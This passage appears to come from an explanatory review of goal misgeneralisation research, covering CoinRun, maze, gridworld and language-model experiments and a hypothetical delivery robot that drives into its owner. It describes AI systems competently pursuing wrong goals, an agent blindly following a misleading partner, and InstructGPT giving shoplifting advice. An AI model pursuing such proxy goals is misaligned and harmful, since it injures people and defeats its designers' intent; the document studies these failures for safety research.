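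Version C gets the same poor score and follows the same smooth line to the door. If its other trips also look purposeful, it meets both of Langosco and colleagues' conditions, even though the fault is in its vision. Shah and colleagues' extra condition is meant to exclude such cases, and it does if the robot would need a new sensor to notice someone kneeling. But a few hundred pictures of kneeling people might be enough to retrain its vision software. In that case the robot would count as capable, and "avoid upright people" would start to look like a misgeneralised goal. Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional, and it needs to be, because the diagnosis here depends on how easily the robot can be retrained.

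Version B also has a weakness. The robot drives at the owner because everyone in training stepped aside, which could have taught it a false belief rather than a wrong goal. If it aims to avoid hurting people but wrongly predicts that the owner will move, that is a capability failure. A robot with the wrong goal would approach the owner in the same way, but the two should behave differently in the last second, when the owner clearly hasn't moved. The robot with the false belief would brake if it still could, and the one with the wrong goal would keep driving.

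Some designs make capability and alignment failures even harder to tell apart. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deals with systems that plan by proposing intermediate targets and estimating whether they can reach them. A poor estimate can make such a system fail to reach a sensible target or favour one it should have rejected. Correcting the estimate therefore reduces both kinds of failure.

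### When better predictions do more harm

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) explain why predicting the world more accurately may not make a robot safer if it has learned the wrong goal. They consider a system that plans with a learned transition model, which predicts what each action will lead to, and a learned reward model, which scores the predicted results. Improving the transition model should reduce capability failures. But if the reward model is biased, the same improvement makes the system better at achieving the wrong goal.

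Suppose the robot's learned reward model deducts 0.1 points for each second and nothing for an injury, because the penalty for injuries was never applied during training. Steering round the owner takes eight extra seconds and loses 0.8 points. A crude transition model treats every solid object as immovable, so it predicts that driving into the owner would stall the robot for a minute and lose 6 points, and the robot steers round. After an upgrade, the transition model correctly predicts that the owner would topple over and delay the robot by only two seconds, losing 0.2 points, so the robot drives into the owner. If the reward model deducted 20 points for an injury, the upgrade would not make the robot more dangerous and might make it safer, because it would foresee injuries that the crude model missed.

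The upgrade did harm here because the old error happened to protect the owner. Ngo and colleagues argue that this can happen, but they don't measure how often it does. Their argument applies most directly to robots with a separate prediction model, and the robot that Liu and colleagues describe turns positions into velocities without one. Ngo and colleagues say it is an open question whether networks of that kind plan implicitly, though they cite a simple car-racing experiment in which networks learned to predict the results of actions as a by-product of learning to drive. A manufacturer's software update meant to fix version C could therefore leave version B unchanged or make it worse.

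### Goals that training cannot tell apart

Version B depends on two goals that earn the same reward throughout training. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a lemma about such goals in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. The paper is mainly about training an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, but the lemma is general. It shows that if two goals recommend exactly the same best behaviour in every training situation, and following one of them somewhere else would be disastrous by the standard of the other, then training on the right goal may still produce a system that pursues the wrong one.

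The proof constructs such a system by choosing one that behaves perfectly by the standard of the wrong goal in every situation. In training, that behaviour is also perfect for the right goal, so the system gets full marks and training does not rule it out. Outside training, in the situation where the goals conflict, the system still behaves perfectly for the wrong goal and therefore very badly for the right one.

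The lemma rests on strong assumptions. The same behaviour must be best for both goals in every training situation. The system must act optimally, which no real robot does. The training procedure must also be indifferent, meaning that, as far as the developers know, it could produce any system that performs optimally in training. Real training procedures tend to favour some goals, such as those that are simpler to learn, and this may make either of the two goals more likely. The lemma therefore shows that good performance in training cannot rule out version B, but it doesn't show that version B is likely.

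Including a single kneeling person in the training data may not solve the problem, even though the two goals would then no longer agree everywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is because training stops at a policy that is good enough. Suppose engineers scale rewards so that every run scores between 0 and 1, include a person who stays put in one training run in 1,000, and accept any policy whose average score is within 0.002 of the best possible. A robot that always drives briskly to the door can lose at most 1 point in that one run, or 0.001 on average, so it passes.

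The same robot could do far worse in use. If it meets a person who stays put on one trip in ten, and driving on loses at least 0.5 on those trips, its average loss is at least 0.05, fifty times the most it could have lost in training. Like the lemma, this theorem concerns what training permits. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that they leave out the biases of real training procedures, so experiments are needed to estimate how likely a robot is to end up like this.

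### Is this just distribution shift?

A sceptic can accept all of this and still doubt that goal misgeneralisation deserves its own name. Machine learning systems have always failed in situations unlike those in their training data, often because they relied on a feature that happened to correlate with the right answer. Shah and colleagues themselves describe several such failures in image recognition as goal misgeneralisation. One program learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture, and another was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler. If relying on a ruler counts as having a misgeneralised goal, the sceptic can say that the term is merely a new name for spurious correlation.

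Nobody in the dispute denies that goal misgeneralisation is a kind of failure under distribution shift. Shah and colleagues justify giving it a separate name mainly by the harm it can cause. In one of their games, an agent that competently pursued the wrong goal earned a heavily negative score, while an agent that moved randomly usually scored about zero.

That argument is weaker for robots than for games. A heavy vehicle that fails to detect someone can kill them without pursuing any goal, and the owner falls just as hard in version C as in version B. A better reason to keep the distinction is that the versions need different repairs. Ngo and colleagues' argument implies that the repair for one can even make another worse. A general label such as "failure under distribution shift" obscures this risk.

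The sceptic is right about image recognition. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that capabilities and goals are hard to separate in systems that only label pictures. In reinforcement learning, they can separate knowledge of how the world works from knowledge of what earns reward. A delivery robot has both image-recognition and reinforcement-learning components, so the distinction is useful for its choice of route and much less so for its vision software.

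### Does the robot have a goal at all?

A deeper objection is that "goal" only summarises behaviour. On this view, "it was trying to reach the door" is a convenient way to describe where the robot went, and there is no goal inside the robot for an investigator to find. Orseau and colleagues partly accept this. Their probability depends on the observer's prior knowledge and on how well the observer can use each kind of explanation, so two investigators could reach different verdicts from the same record.

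Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that nobody can measure objectively whether a system is directed towards a goal. They ask what it would mean for a mouse in a maze to have the goal of eating cheese. The mouse might want that particular piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and its route through the maze fits all three. The record of the accident on the front path might also fit three goals: "drive briskly to the door", "reach the door within a minute" and "drive briskly to the door unless something heavy is in the way". Yet these goals predict different behaviour when the next obstacle is a parked car.

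They think looking inside the system does not settle the matter either, because different internal arrangements can produce the same behaviour. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had more success with a different kind of system in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave a language model with about 20 billion parameters a text map of a maze and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. They could decode a rough map from the model's internal activity, including the model's position and the goal's, as well as plans several steps long. The model's moves were broadly consistent with what they decoded.

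The two results are compatible because Rajcic and Søgaard searched the fixed weights of very small networks, while Arghal and colleagues read the activity of a large one as it worked. Decoding the goal square from that activity does not prove that the model was pursuing it, since the square was marked on the map the model had been given. But the finding counts against the claim that there is never a goal to find inside a network.

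Maze runs by Arghal and colleagues show how little we can conclude from behaviour alone. In one version, the maze contained a key that opened nothing. The model still reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17 per cent, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves went towards the key. Those figures would fit either a weak second goal of collecting keys or a habit of being distracted by things that usually matter in mazes. An observer can also mistake poor skill for a different goal, because a system that keeps failing at a task may be unable to do it.

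Both 2022 definitions survive the objection, since they need only a description of a goal that predicts what the system will do. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using such descriptions as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions. They discuss measuring what a system can do in separate, controlled trials before judging what it does with those abilities, a method that suits accident investigations well. An investigator can follow it without deciding whether the robot "really" wanted to reach the door, because what matters is how the robot behaves when someone changes one thing at a time.

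### What to check after an accident

Several faults can contribute to one accident, and a robot with poor vision may also have learned a bad goal. With that caution, these observations would help to tell versions A, B and C apart:

- The score of the accident under the training formula, compared with the score for waiting or steering round. In version A the collision scores at least as well. In versions B and C it scores much worse.
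- What the robot's software registered on the path. In version B it tracked a person in the right place until the impact. In version C it registered a shrub, or nothing.
- What the robot did in the last second. If it had tracked the owner and braked hard once they failed to move, it probably made a bad prediction. If it could have braked and drove on, the fault is more likely to be version A or B.
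- How often people stayed in the robot's way during training. In version B this happened rarely or never. In version C it happened often, and the robot learned to give way.
- A repeat of the approach with an upright dummy that does not move. The robots in versions A and B hit it, and the robot in version C stops or goes round.
- The effect of a little extra training, under the same formula, with upright people who stay put. This should change the behaviour of the robot in version B. The robot in version A would still gain by shoving, and the robot in version C would still fail to see someone kneeling.

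## Experiments: game-playing agents that competently pursued the wrong goal

The lemma and the theorem about training show that version B of the accident is possible, but not that training ever produces it. In 2021 and 2022, two research groups trained agents that did fail in this way. (An agent here is a trained program that acts in a game or simulated world.) Games suit this work because researchers can change one feature of a level and run the same agent thousands of times, which nobody can do with a robot and its owner. In most of the experiments, the agent trains where the intended goal and some simpler goal require the same actions. The researchers then make the two goals conflict and watch what the agent does.

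### CoinRun

CoinRun is a simple platform game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin at the right end. Touching an obstacle ends the level, and only the coin earns reward. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to test how well agents cope with levels they have never seen, and a generator produces as many different levels as researchers need. But the coin was always at the far right, so "get the coin" and "get to the end" earned the same reward.

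Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million steps, then gave it new levels in which the coin could be anywhere within reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. It ran past the coin less often when they had moved the coin in even a few per cent of the training levels.

An agent that runs to the right will still hit many coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, and their agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 test levels. A crude program that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50 per cent. With so many levels, the gap of 3.63 percentage points is too large to be luck, but an agent that avoids monsters and doesn't get stuck would gain a few percentage points without looking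 for coins. In one level, the agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin lay in plain view behind it. Armstrong and his colleagues were promoting their own remedy for the problem, but these figures come from agents that did not use it.

Langosco and colleagues report that the agent in their original experiment missed the coin less often than a policy that could not see it would have. This suggests that the coin made some difference to the agent, since otherwise the two rates should have been about equal. But when Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible to ten agents of their own, trained with a different algorithm, the agents earned almost exactly the same reward as before.

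The teams used different agents and baselines, so their results don't strictly contradict each other. Perhaps the coin slightly influenced the first agent's route but not the others'. If so, "the agent ignores the coin" is a little too strong for the first agent. But an agent that had learned the intended goal would go back for a coin it had passed, and the agent Armstrong and his co-authors watched kept jumping at the wall instead.

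### Cheese, gems and keys

Koch and colleagues also trained an agent to find a piece of cheese in randomly generated mazes. The cheese was always in the top right corner during training. They report that when they put the cheese somewhere else, the agent ignored it and went to the corner.

A later study, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), found a more complicated pattern in one of the original team's maze agents. This agent had trained with the cheese always inside the top right five-by-five block of squares. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split at a junction, it reached the cheese 71.4 per cent of the time.

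The agent's choice of direction depended partly on the maze's layout. Always guessing that it would go to the cheese would have been right 71.4 per cent of the time, but a statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4 per cent of the time. The agent's straight-line distance from the cheese at the junction helped predict its choice even after the model allowed for the number of steps needed to reach it.

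Mini and colleagues also looked inside the network and found that 11 of the 128 channels in one layer tracked the position of the cheese. By raising one of that layer's 32,768 numbers, they could often send the agent to a spot where there was no cheese, though they could not send it everywhere. The network had therefore learned something about the cheese as well as the corner, and the maze affected which of them determined the agent's route.

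A delivery robot could be just as inconsistent. Training might teach it both to go round people and to keep heading for the door, with the person's distance determining which it does. It might go round a test dummy in seven trials out of ten, but if the testers happened to try only the distances at which it goes round, it would pass every trial.

In CoinRun and the cheese maze, the agent could learn to go to a place instead of an object. Koch and colleagues therefore designed another maze in which position did not help and the agent had to choose between colour and shape. In the version that Langosco and colleagues published, the agent trained to reach a yellow line, which could be anywhere in the maze. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red line instead. The agent went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 runs, so it had mostly generalised by colour rather than shape.

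The agent learned the wrong goal if its designers wanted it to collect lines, but the right one if they wanted it to collect yellow things. The training reward didn't favour either goal. Researchers still use this experimental design. For example, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains maze agents to reach objects that come in three colours and four shapes.

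The third kind of maze contains keys and chests. The agent earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In the test, there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest.

This detour alone reduced the agent's reward only slightly. Training discounted later rewards by a factor γ of 0.999 per step, so opening a chest 100 steps late loses about 10 per cent of its value. But the game also displays collected keys in a corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally lost more reward by spending the rest of the run trying to reach those pictures instead of opening the remaining chests.

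Marklund and colleagues' hypothetical robot, which parks at the gate, also pursued a means instead of an end, but it earned reward for doing so, whereas agents in the keys-and-chests game earned none for collecting keys. In 2025, Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt both that game and the cheese maze, and standard training still produced agents that pursued the wrong goal.

### The permeable wall

Langosco and colleagues found that "reach the end of the level" did not fit every part of the CoinRun agent, though it seems a fair description of what the agent had learned.

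Like many reinforcement learning systems, the agent has two outputs. The actor is the policy, which chooses the next action. The critic estimates the total reward still to come from the current state,

V(s) = E[R_t | s_t = s],

where R_t is the discounted sum of rewards from moment t onwards. Training uses the critic's estimate to judge each action. In simplified form, it computes

δ = r_t + γ V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t),

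and makes the action more likely if δ is positive, meaning that things turned out better than the critic had estimated. Once training ends, the actor alone controls the character. The actor and critic share most of the network, so it would be natural to expect them to generalise in the same way.

To test this, Langosco and colleagues let the character pass through the wall at the end of the level. With a solid wall, an agent trying to reach the wall and one that just kept moving right would behave the same way. The critic's estimate was highest at the wall, and the coin made no discernible difference to it. The actor ran through the wall in all 114 cases, although it would have stopped there if it sought the states its critic rated highest. What the critic had learned is therefore well described as "reach the end wall", but what the actor had learned is better described as "keep moving right".

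The experiment shows that engineers have to test a robot's actor itself rather than infer the robot's goal from its critic. Suppose they examine a delivery robot and find that its critic predicts a large loss whenever a person is close ahead. They might conclude that the robot will slow down, but its actor may not have learned to do so. The result comes from one agent in one game, so it does not show how often actors and critics diverge.

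### Monsters and trees

Shah and colleagues then studied failures that do not depend on someone rearranging the level. In their Monster Gridworld, an agent moves around a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. Picking up an apple earns 1 point, and picking up a shield earns nothing. Meeting a monster loses 1 point, unless the agent is carrying a shield, in which case the monster and the shield both disappear. The best policy is to focus on shields while monsters remain and on apples once the monsters are gone.

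The researchers trained some agents in episodes of 25 steps and others in episodes of 100 or 200 steps, then tested them all for 200 steps. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so the agents trained for 25 steps rarely saw a grid without them. In the test, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields. They ended up with more shields and fewer apples than the agents trained for 200 steps. The agents trained for 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained for 200. Once the monsters were gone, both picked up shields about as often as an agent that moved at random.

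Unlike CoinRun, this game gave the agents evidence during training that could distinguish the two goals. Even in 25-step episodes, they earned points for eating apples and never for collecting shields. But an agent that always preferred shields would still have scored well in such short episodes. The agents learned a preference for shields that was too strong but not absolute. This made them overcautious, and they kept collecting shields after the danger was gone.

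In Tree Gridworld, the agent changes its own situation by getting better at its task. It earns 1 point for each tree it chops down on a grid that can hold up to ten. New trees grow, but more slowly when fewer are left. With n trees standing, where n is below ten, the chance of a new tree at each step is

r = max(r_min, r_max × log(1 + n) / log(1 + 10)),

with r_max = 0.3 and r_min = 0.000001. The consequences of taking the last tree are therefore out of all proportion to those of taking any other:

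| Trees standing | Chance of a new tree per step | Average wait for a new tree |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 28.8% | 3.5 steps |
| 5 | 22.4% | 4.5 steps |
| 1 | 8.7% | 11.5 steps |
| 0 | 0.0001% | 1,000,000 steps |

The agent learned continuously in 256 copies of this world, with no separate test and no resets. At first it moved at random and rarely chopped anything, so there were usually ten trees. As it became more skilful, its reward rose and the number of trees fell. It then cleared most of the copies and earned almost nothing for a long time. Eventually it learned to chop readily when there were seven or more trees and to leave them alone otherwise. When the researchers set r_min to zero, the trees never came back and the agent never recovered.

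Until the collapse, the agent was too clumsy to do lasting damage, so chopping faster had always been an improvement. Shah and colleagues treat everything the agent experienced before then as its training, and the bare grid as the new situation. On this view, a robot that keeps learning after it is sold could still fail as version B does, since each new action tests what it has learned so far.

However, the trees are a less convincing example of a wrong goal than the coin. The agent had little experience of a nearly empty grid, so it may have been unable to predict that chopping the last trees would stop new ones growing, in which case the collapse would be a capability failure. Version B raised the same doubt, but the robot's behaviour in the last second before the collision would help to settle it, and the tree experiment has no equivalent moment.

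### The model that asked "What's 6?"

Shah and colleagues also produced an example without reinforcement learning. They asked Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, to work out sums such as x + y − 3. The model was supposed to ask the user for the value of each unknown and then give the answer. Its only training for the task was a prompt containing ten worked examples, each with exactly two unknowns. The researchers then tested it on sums with zero to three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number of unknowns.

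According to the prompt, the computer gives the value of the expression once all the variables are known. The model asked suitable questions when there were one or three unknowns, but it also asked a question when there were none. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?", and when the user replied "6", it answered 8. Shah and colleagues conclude that the model's goal was to question the user at least once before answering.

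The computer's first line in every example was a question, and the model may have been continuing that pattern. This simpler description fits the behaviour about as well. In the agent and device calculation, "after a new sum, ask about something in it" is a short fixed rule, so the case for calling the model an agent is weak. The example can still meet Shah and colleagues' definition, which does not involve comparing agents with devices.

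The model also made arithmetic errors. In one sample, where u was −4, it gave 6 + u as −4 instead of 2. But such errors cannot explain its question about the value of a number it had just been given.

### The misleading partner

In the remaining experiment, described in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022) set out to build an agent that could learn a task by watching somebody else do it. They placed it in a simulated three-dimensional landscape with bumpy ground, obstacles and several coloured spheres. The agent had to visit the spheres in the correct order. They didn't tell it the order, which changed from one episode to the next. The agent gained 1 point for each correct sphere and lost 1 point for each incorrect one. With five spheres, a random guess at the order has a 1 in 12 chance of being right.

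For part of the time, a partner that knew the order accompanied the agent, so the agent could follow the partner and then continue alone. The agent learned to do this very well. In 1,000 trials with a reliable partner, every circuit it completed went in the direction the partner had shown, although the opposite direction would have earned the same reward.

Bhoopchand and colleagues then paired the agent with a partner that demonstrated a wrong order. The agent followed the partner, then repeated the wrong route alone after the partner disappeared. They described this as misgeneralisation and called it unsurprising, because the agent had trained only with near-perfect partners.

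Shah and colleagues tested the same agent more systematically in 100 trials, each with five spheres in a 32-by-32-metre landscape and a partner that always went to an incorrect sphere next. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it followed its partner from one wrong sphere to the next and lost points as it went. It scored far worse than an agent that moved at random, which would usually finish with 0 or 1 because it seldom reaches any sphere and so avoids most of the penalties.

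The agent also received its recent rewards as part of its input, so it had the information it needed to notice that the partner was unreliable and look for the right order itself, but it had not learned to use the information that way.

The reward was correct throughout, but the designers also trained the network to predict where its partner was. Agents trained without this second signal failed at the task. The signal did not reward the agent for following, but it made the partner prominent in what the network learned, which may have made blind following more likely.

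### From the spheres to the front path

Of these results, the one with the misleading partner is most like version B of the delivery robot. In both cases, others stopped behaving as they had in training, where the partner had always gone the right way and people had always stepped aside for the robot. Both reward formulas contained the right penalty, but an agent that followed a good partner would rarely have incurred it, and the robot never incurred the penalty for hitting someone.

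It is also the clearest case here of a trained agent repeatedly doing something that its reward formula penalised. By contrast, the CoinRun agent ignored the coin but still avoided the monsters, and the agent in Monster Gridworld collected more protection than it needed. Both had met those dangers throughout training and kept the skill of avoiding them. This is mildly encouraging for robots trained in "ghost mode", which have to practise going round people as the CoinRun agent had to practise jumping over obstacles.

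The comparison fails when a person is in the way, because the robot has to avoid its owner, while the agent was following its partner. A wrong sphere lost the agent a point and injured nobody. The agent could also have learned from its first penalty and changed course, with plenty of time to make up the loss. The robot's first collision with its owner would already be the harm that the designers wanted to prevent.

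No agent in any of these experiments faced a person it could hurt. The closest case was in the work of Bhoopchand and colleagues, where a team member controlled a character that showed the agent the correct route in some tests. In many others, they replayed a human player's recorded movements. They switched off collisions for the recorded character so that the agent could not get in its way, so the agent could not have knocked it over either.

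### How much arranging the examples took

The experiments show that the failure can happen, but they give little evidence of how often it happens, because the researchers built most of them to produce it. Koch and colleagues took the cheese maze from a 2020 proposal by Evan Hubinger, and the keys and chests from a 2019 proposal by Matthew Barnett. Both proposals described the expected failure before anyone had trained an agent. CoinRun is a partial exception, since the game already put the coin at the end of the level and the researchers only had to move it.

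In their forum post *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues recount from memory how they arrived at each example, and they are open about how much adjustment the examples needed. For Monster Gridworld, they knew from the start which failure they wanted, but the early agents did not show it. Some ran away from the monsters instead of collecting shields, so the researchers made the monsters faster. Others wandered with little sign of planning, perhaps because the apples and shields were too close together.

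Tree Gridworld was originally meant to be a version of the same game in which the agent never stopped learning. The team could not find an algorithm that learned it, so they took out the shields and kept a simpler task. The "What's 6?" example worked at once, and the misleading partner needed no adjustment.

Other attempts to produce this failure never worked well enough to publish. In one, the team expected a language model that summarised news articles to learn that summaries should state facts about the real world, and thought it might then invent some when given an essay that contained none. It sometimes did, but its behaviour was generally odd and did not look like competent pursuit of a wrong goal. A reader who sees only the published examples could easily overestimate how readily the failure appears.

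For a fairer estimate, researchers would list the features that stayed fixed in an agent's training, whether or not they looked suspicious, then change each one in turn and count how many changes led to a wrong goal. Shah and colleagues suggest a study of this kind. For the delivery robot, the list might include people's posture, their habit of stepping aside and the absence of dogs.

Examples that nobody designed would be better evidence of how often goal misgeneralisation happens than designed experiments are, but it is harder to establish that their training feedback was correct. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on people's ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless. It nevertheless gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery shop. This could be goal misgeneralisation, if the model had learned from harmless questions to be informative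 and then did the same with harmful ones. But OpenAI had told the raters to put helpfulness first during training, so they might have given the advice a high score, in which case the cause would be incorrect feedback rather than goal misgeneralisation.

One test, suggested in the forum post, is to ask how the raters would have reacted if the model had politely declined. If they would have preferred that, the model had learned the wrong goal. The team asked people who had worked on InstructGPT, who guessed that some raters would have scored the harmful answer highly and others would have marked it down. A manufacturer that trained a delivery robot on customers' ratings could face the same difficulty if some customers gave high marks to fast deliveries that had forced people off the path.

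## Experiments: what decides the goal an agent learns, and which training changes correct it

In most of the game experiments, researchers started with a wrong goal they expected an agent to learn and designed the training to produce it. A robot manufacturer starts with a training plan instead and needs to know which goal the robot will learn, ideally before it operates near people.

### Predicting the goal from the training

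Jason Brown and Edward Young attempted this kind of prediction for small maze agents in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026). They first trained 12 agents, each to reach a different object, such as a red cross. An agent gained 1 point for reaching its object and lost 0.1 points for each step that didn't reach it. Brown and Young then trained copies of these agents on a second object, which produced 96 more agents.

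They then put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They ran each of the 108 agents 100 times on each of 276 pairs of objects. Some pairs included a colour or shape that none of these agents had trained on.

An agent's choices can be predictable even in situations its training never covered. Brown and Young tested this with agents that had never had to choose between objects in training. They used three quarters of the object pairs to give each object a score, similar to a chess rating. The scores then predicted which object the agent would favour in 89.7 per cent of the remaining pairs, excluding near ties. That average also covers 190 further agents, which trained with an unrewarded second object in the maze.

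Agents generally favoured shape over colour, but this depended heavily on the shape. An agent trained on a red cross strongly favoured crosses over red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly favoured red objects and only weakly favoured diamonds.

After the second stage of training, agents were also still attracted to the first object's features, even when the second object did not share them. When the two objects shared a feature, agents learned less about the second object's new feature. For example, an agent trained on red crosses and then red rings should end up less attracted to rings than one trained on blue crosses and then red rings.

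Brown and Young predict these preferences with a method they call latent policy gradients, which simulates the training of a drastically simplified agent:

1. Ten numbers, written w, stand in for the 4.8 million in the real network. There are as many of them as there are colours and shapes.
2. The value of an object is v = φ · Sw. Here φ marks which colour and shape the object has, and S is a table of how readily the network learns about each feature and how far learning about one affects another.
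3. Values determine choices. With objects A and B in the maze, the chance of reaching A first is e^(v_A) / (e^(v_A) + e^(v_B) + 1), where the 1 stands for reaching neither.
4. The simulation adjusts w in small steps to make the training object a more likely choice. An extra term, weighted by a number τ, keeps the choice from becoming certain. A second training stage carries on from the w that the first one produced.
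5. An outer loop compares the predictions with the real agents' choices and adjusts S, τ and the starting value of w. The same 57 fitted numbers serve all 298 agents.

If w starts at zero and the training object g is alone in the maze, step 4 settles at a point where any other object x has the value

v_x = (1/τ) × (φ_x · SSᵀφ_g) / (φ_g · SSᵀφ_g).

The fraction measures how similar the two objects are for this kind of network. With the published values of S and τ, an agent trained on a red cross gives a blue cross a value of about 0.90 and a red diamond about 0.42. In a maze with both, the formula predicts that the agent will reach the blue cross first 49 per cent of the time, the red diamond first 31 per cent and neither 20 per cent.

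The full method identified the favoured object in 79 to 88 per cent of pairs, depending on how the calculation treats runs that reached neither object. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one training stage, it still predicted the agents with two stages far better than a uniform guess. Using only the last stage made the predictions much worse, but ignoring the order of the stages made them only slightly worse, so the order matters in particular cases but explains little of the overall variation.

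A manufacturer might first train its robot to cross empty yards quickly and later to share paths with people. If the maze results carried over, some of the robot's tendency to head for the door would survive the second stage, and an engineer who checked only that stage would miss it. It is far from certain that they would carry over, since Brown and Young used one type of network, one kind of maze and one training run per agent. Their method also needs a list of the relevant features, so it could not predict how a robot treats kneeling people unless someone had listed posture.

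### Colour or shape?

The preference for shape conflicts with the 2022 experiment in which an agent trained on a yellow line usually chose a yellow gem over a red line. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) investigated that result by training more than 1,000 agents.

They first noticed that the game shrinks each image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it, which made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. They therefore drew new objects in pure colours and used small mazes without dead ends. Most of their first 100 agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so the shrinking cannot be the whole explanation.

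When the line was green instead of red, many agents preferred the line and others still preferred the gem. All the agents went through the same training procedure and differed only in their random seed, a number that sets the network's starting values and selects the training mazes.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace the split to the way computers store colour. An image reaches the agent as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line in either the red or the green grid. An agent that relies on the red grid will find a yellow gem but not a green line, while one that relies on the green grid can find both. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think the agents that chose the line relied on the green grid. The reward was the same whichever grid an agent used, and the designers had no reason to care which it was.

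A further test partly supports this account. On plain black backgrounds, about half the agents preferred a red line to a green line, and the rest preferred the green. This preference accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in how strongly agents preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

Several differences might explain why Brown and Young found the opposite preference. Their objects came in single-grid colours or black, whereas yellow uses two grids, and they used different shapes and a different network. The choice of object seems to matter a great deal, because their own red-diamond agent favoured colour. Neither team tested its agents on the other's objects, so it is unclear how much each difference contributes. Whether an agent prefers colour or shape seems to depend on which colour and which shape, so there is probably no general answer.

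The effect of the random seed is more worrying for robots. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and only one of them both navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If a manufacturer retrains its robot for each software release, the robot could learn a different proxy goal each time, even with the same simulator and reward. If one release passed a test with a stationary dummy, the result would apply only to that release.

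### Looking for goals inside the network

A single score for each object also hides how an agent's goal can change with the situation. Mini and colleagues studied a maze agent that chose between the cheese and the corner partly by distance. They found mostly the same pattern in over a dozen other networks trained with the cheese in different regions. Brown and Young averaged their scores over randomly placed objects, so the scores could not show such an effect.

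To check what the 11 cheese-tracking channels did, Mini and colleagues replaced the activity in those channels with activity recorded in another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the agent's most likely move at the junction changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, the move changed in 11 per cent. The channels therefore influence the agent mainly by tracking where the cheese is. Moving the cheese steered the agent more reliably than editing the channels, which suggests that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms that the researchers did not find.

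An engineer could try the same swap on a delivery robot, replacing its internal record of a person straight ahead with one of a person well to the side. If the driving does not change, the robot may be tracking people without using that information when it drives, as in version B. The engineer would learn more from this test than from finding a channel that tracks people, which shows only that the robot has detected them.

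But some networks may have no such channel to swap. A summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, describes a network that collects three coloured keys in a fixed order and then a gem. It used the same channels for all four objects, and the strength of the activity varied with the target. The agent normally chose the blue key first 93 per cent of the time. Adding one constant to every number in a layer made it choose the green key first 94 per cent of the time. Most of these results come from one saved copy of one small network, but they show that not every network represents its goals the way the cheese-maze network does.

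### Varying the training levels

The most direct remedy is to train the agent in situations where pursuing the proxy goal doesn't always earn the reward. Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in some CoinRun training levels, so an agent that always ran right would sometimes miss its reward. Randomising the coin's position in just 2 per cent of levels greatly reduced how often the agent ignored the coin in the test, and randomising it in more levels reduced this further.

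Correcting the agent's goal took more variety in the cheese maze. Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere within a region in the top right corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agent went to the cheese more often as the region grew, but it kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. The amount of variety needed therefore depends on the task.

They suggest that an agent is more likely to learn a proxy goal that is simpler than the intended goal or provides reward more often. Both could apply to the robot. The formula from Liu and colleagues rewards progress throughout the trip but applies the collision penalty only when something has gone wrong. If people always step aside, the robot gets constant reinforcement for driving to the door and hardly any for not hitting anyone.

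For version B, the equivalent of moving the coin is to have some simulated people stay where they are. To think of this, the designers have to realise that people in the simulator always make way and that the robot might come to depend on it, but they don't have to imagine an owner who is weeding. Ghost mode goes further than 2 per cent, because nobody in the simulator ever makes way for the robot. It doesn't vary people's posture, though, so the designers would have to think of that separately.

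### Choosing the levels with the most regret

As Abdel Sadek and colleagues showed, training may leave a proxy goal in place if the situations that reveal it are too rare. Their remedy, which they published in July 2025, is to train on the situations in which the agent has the most regret. The regret of a policy π in a level θ is the gap between the best possible expected score there and the policy's own,

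G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ).

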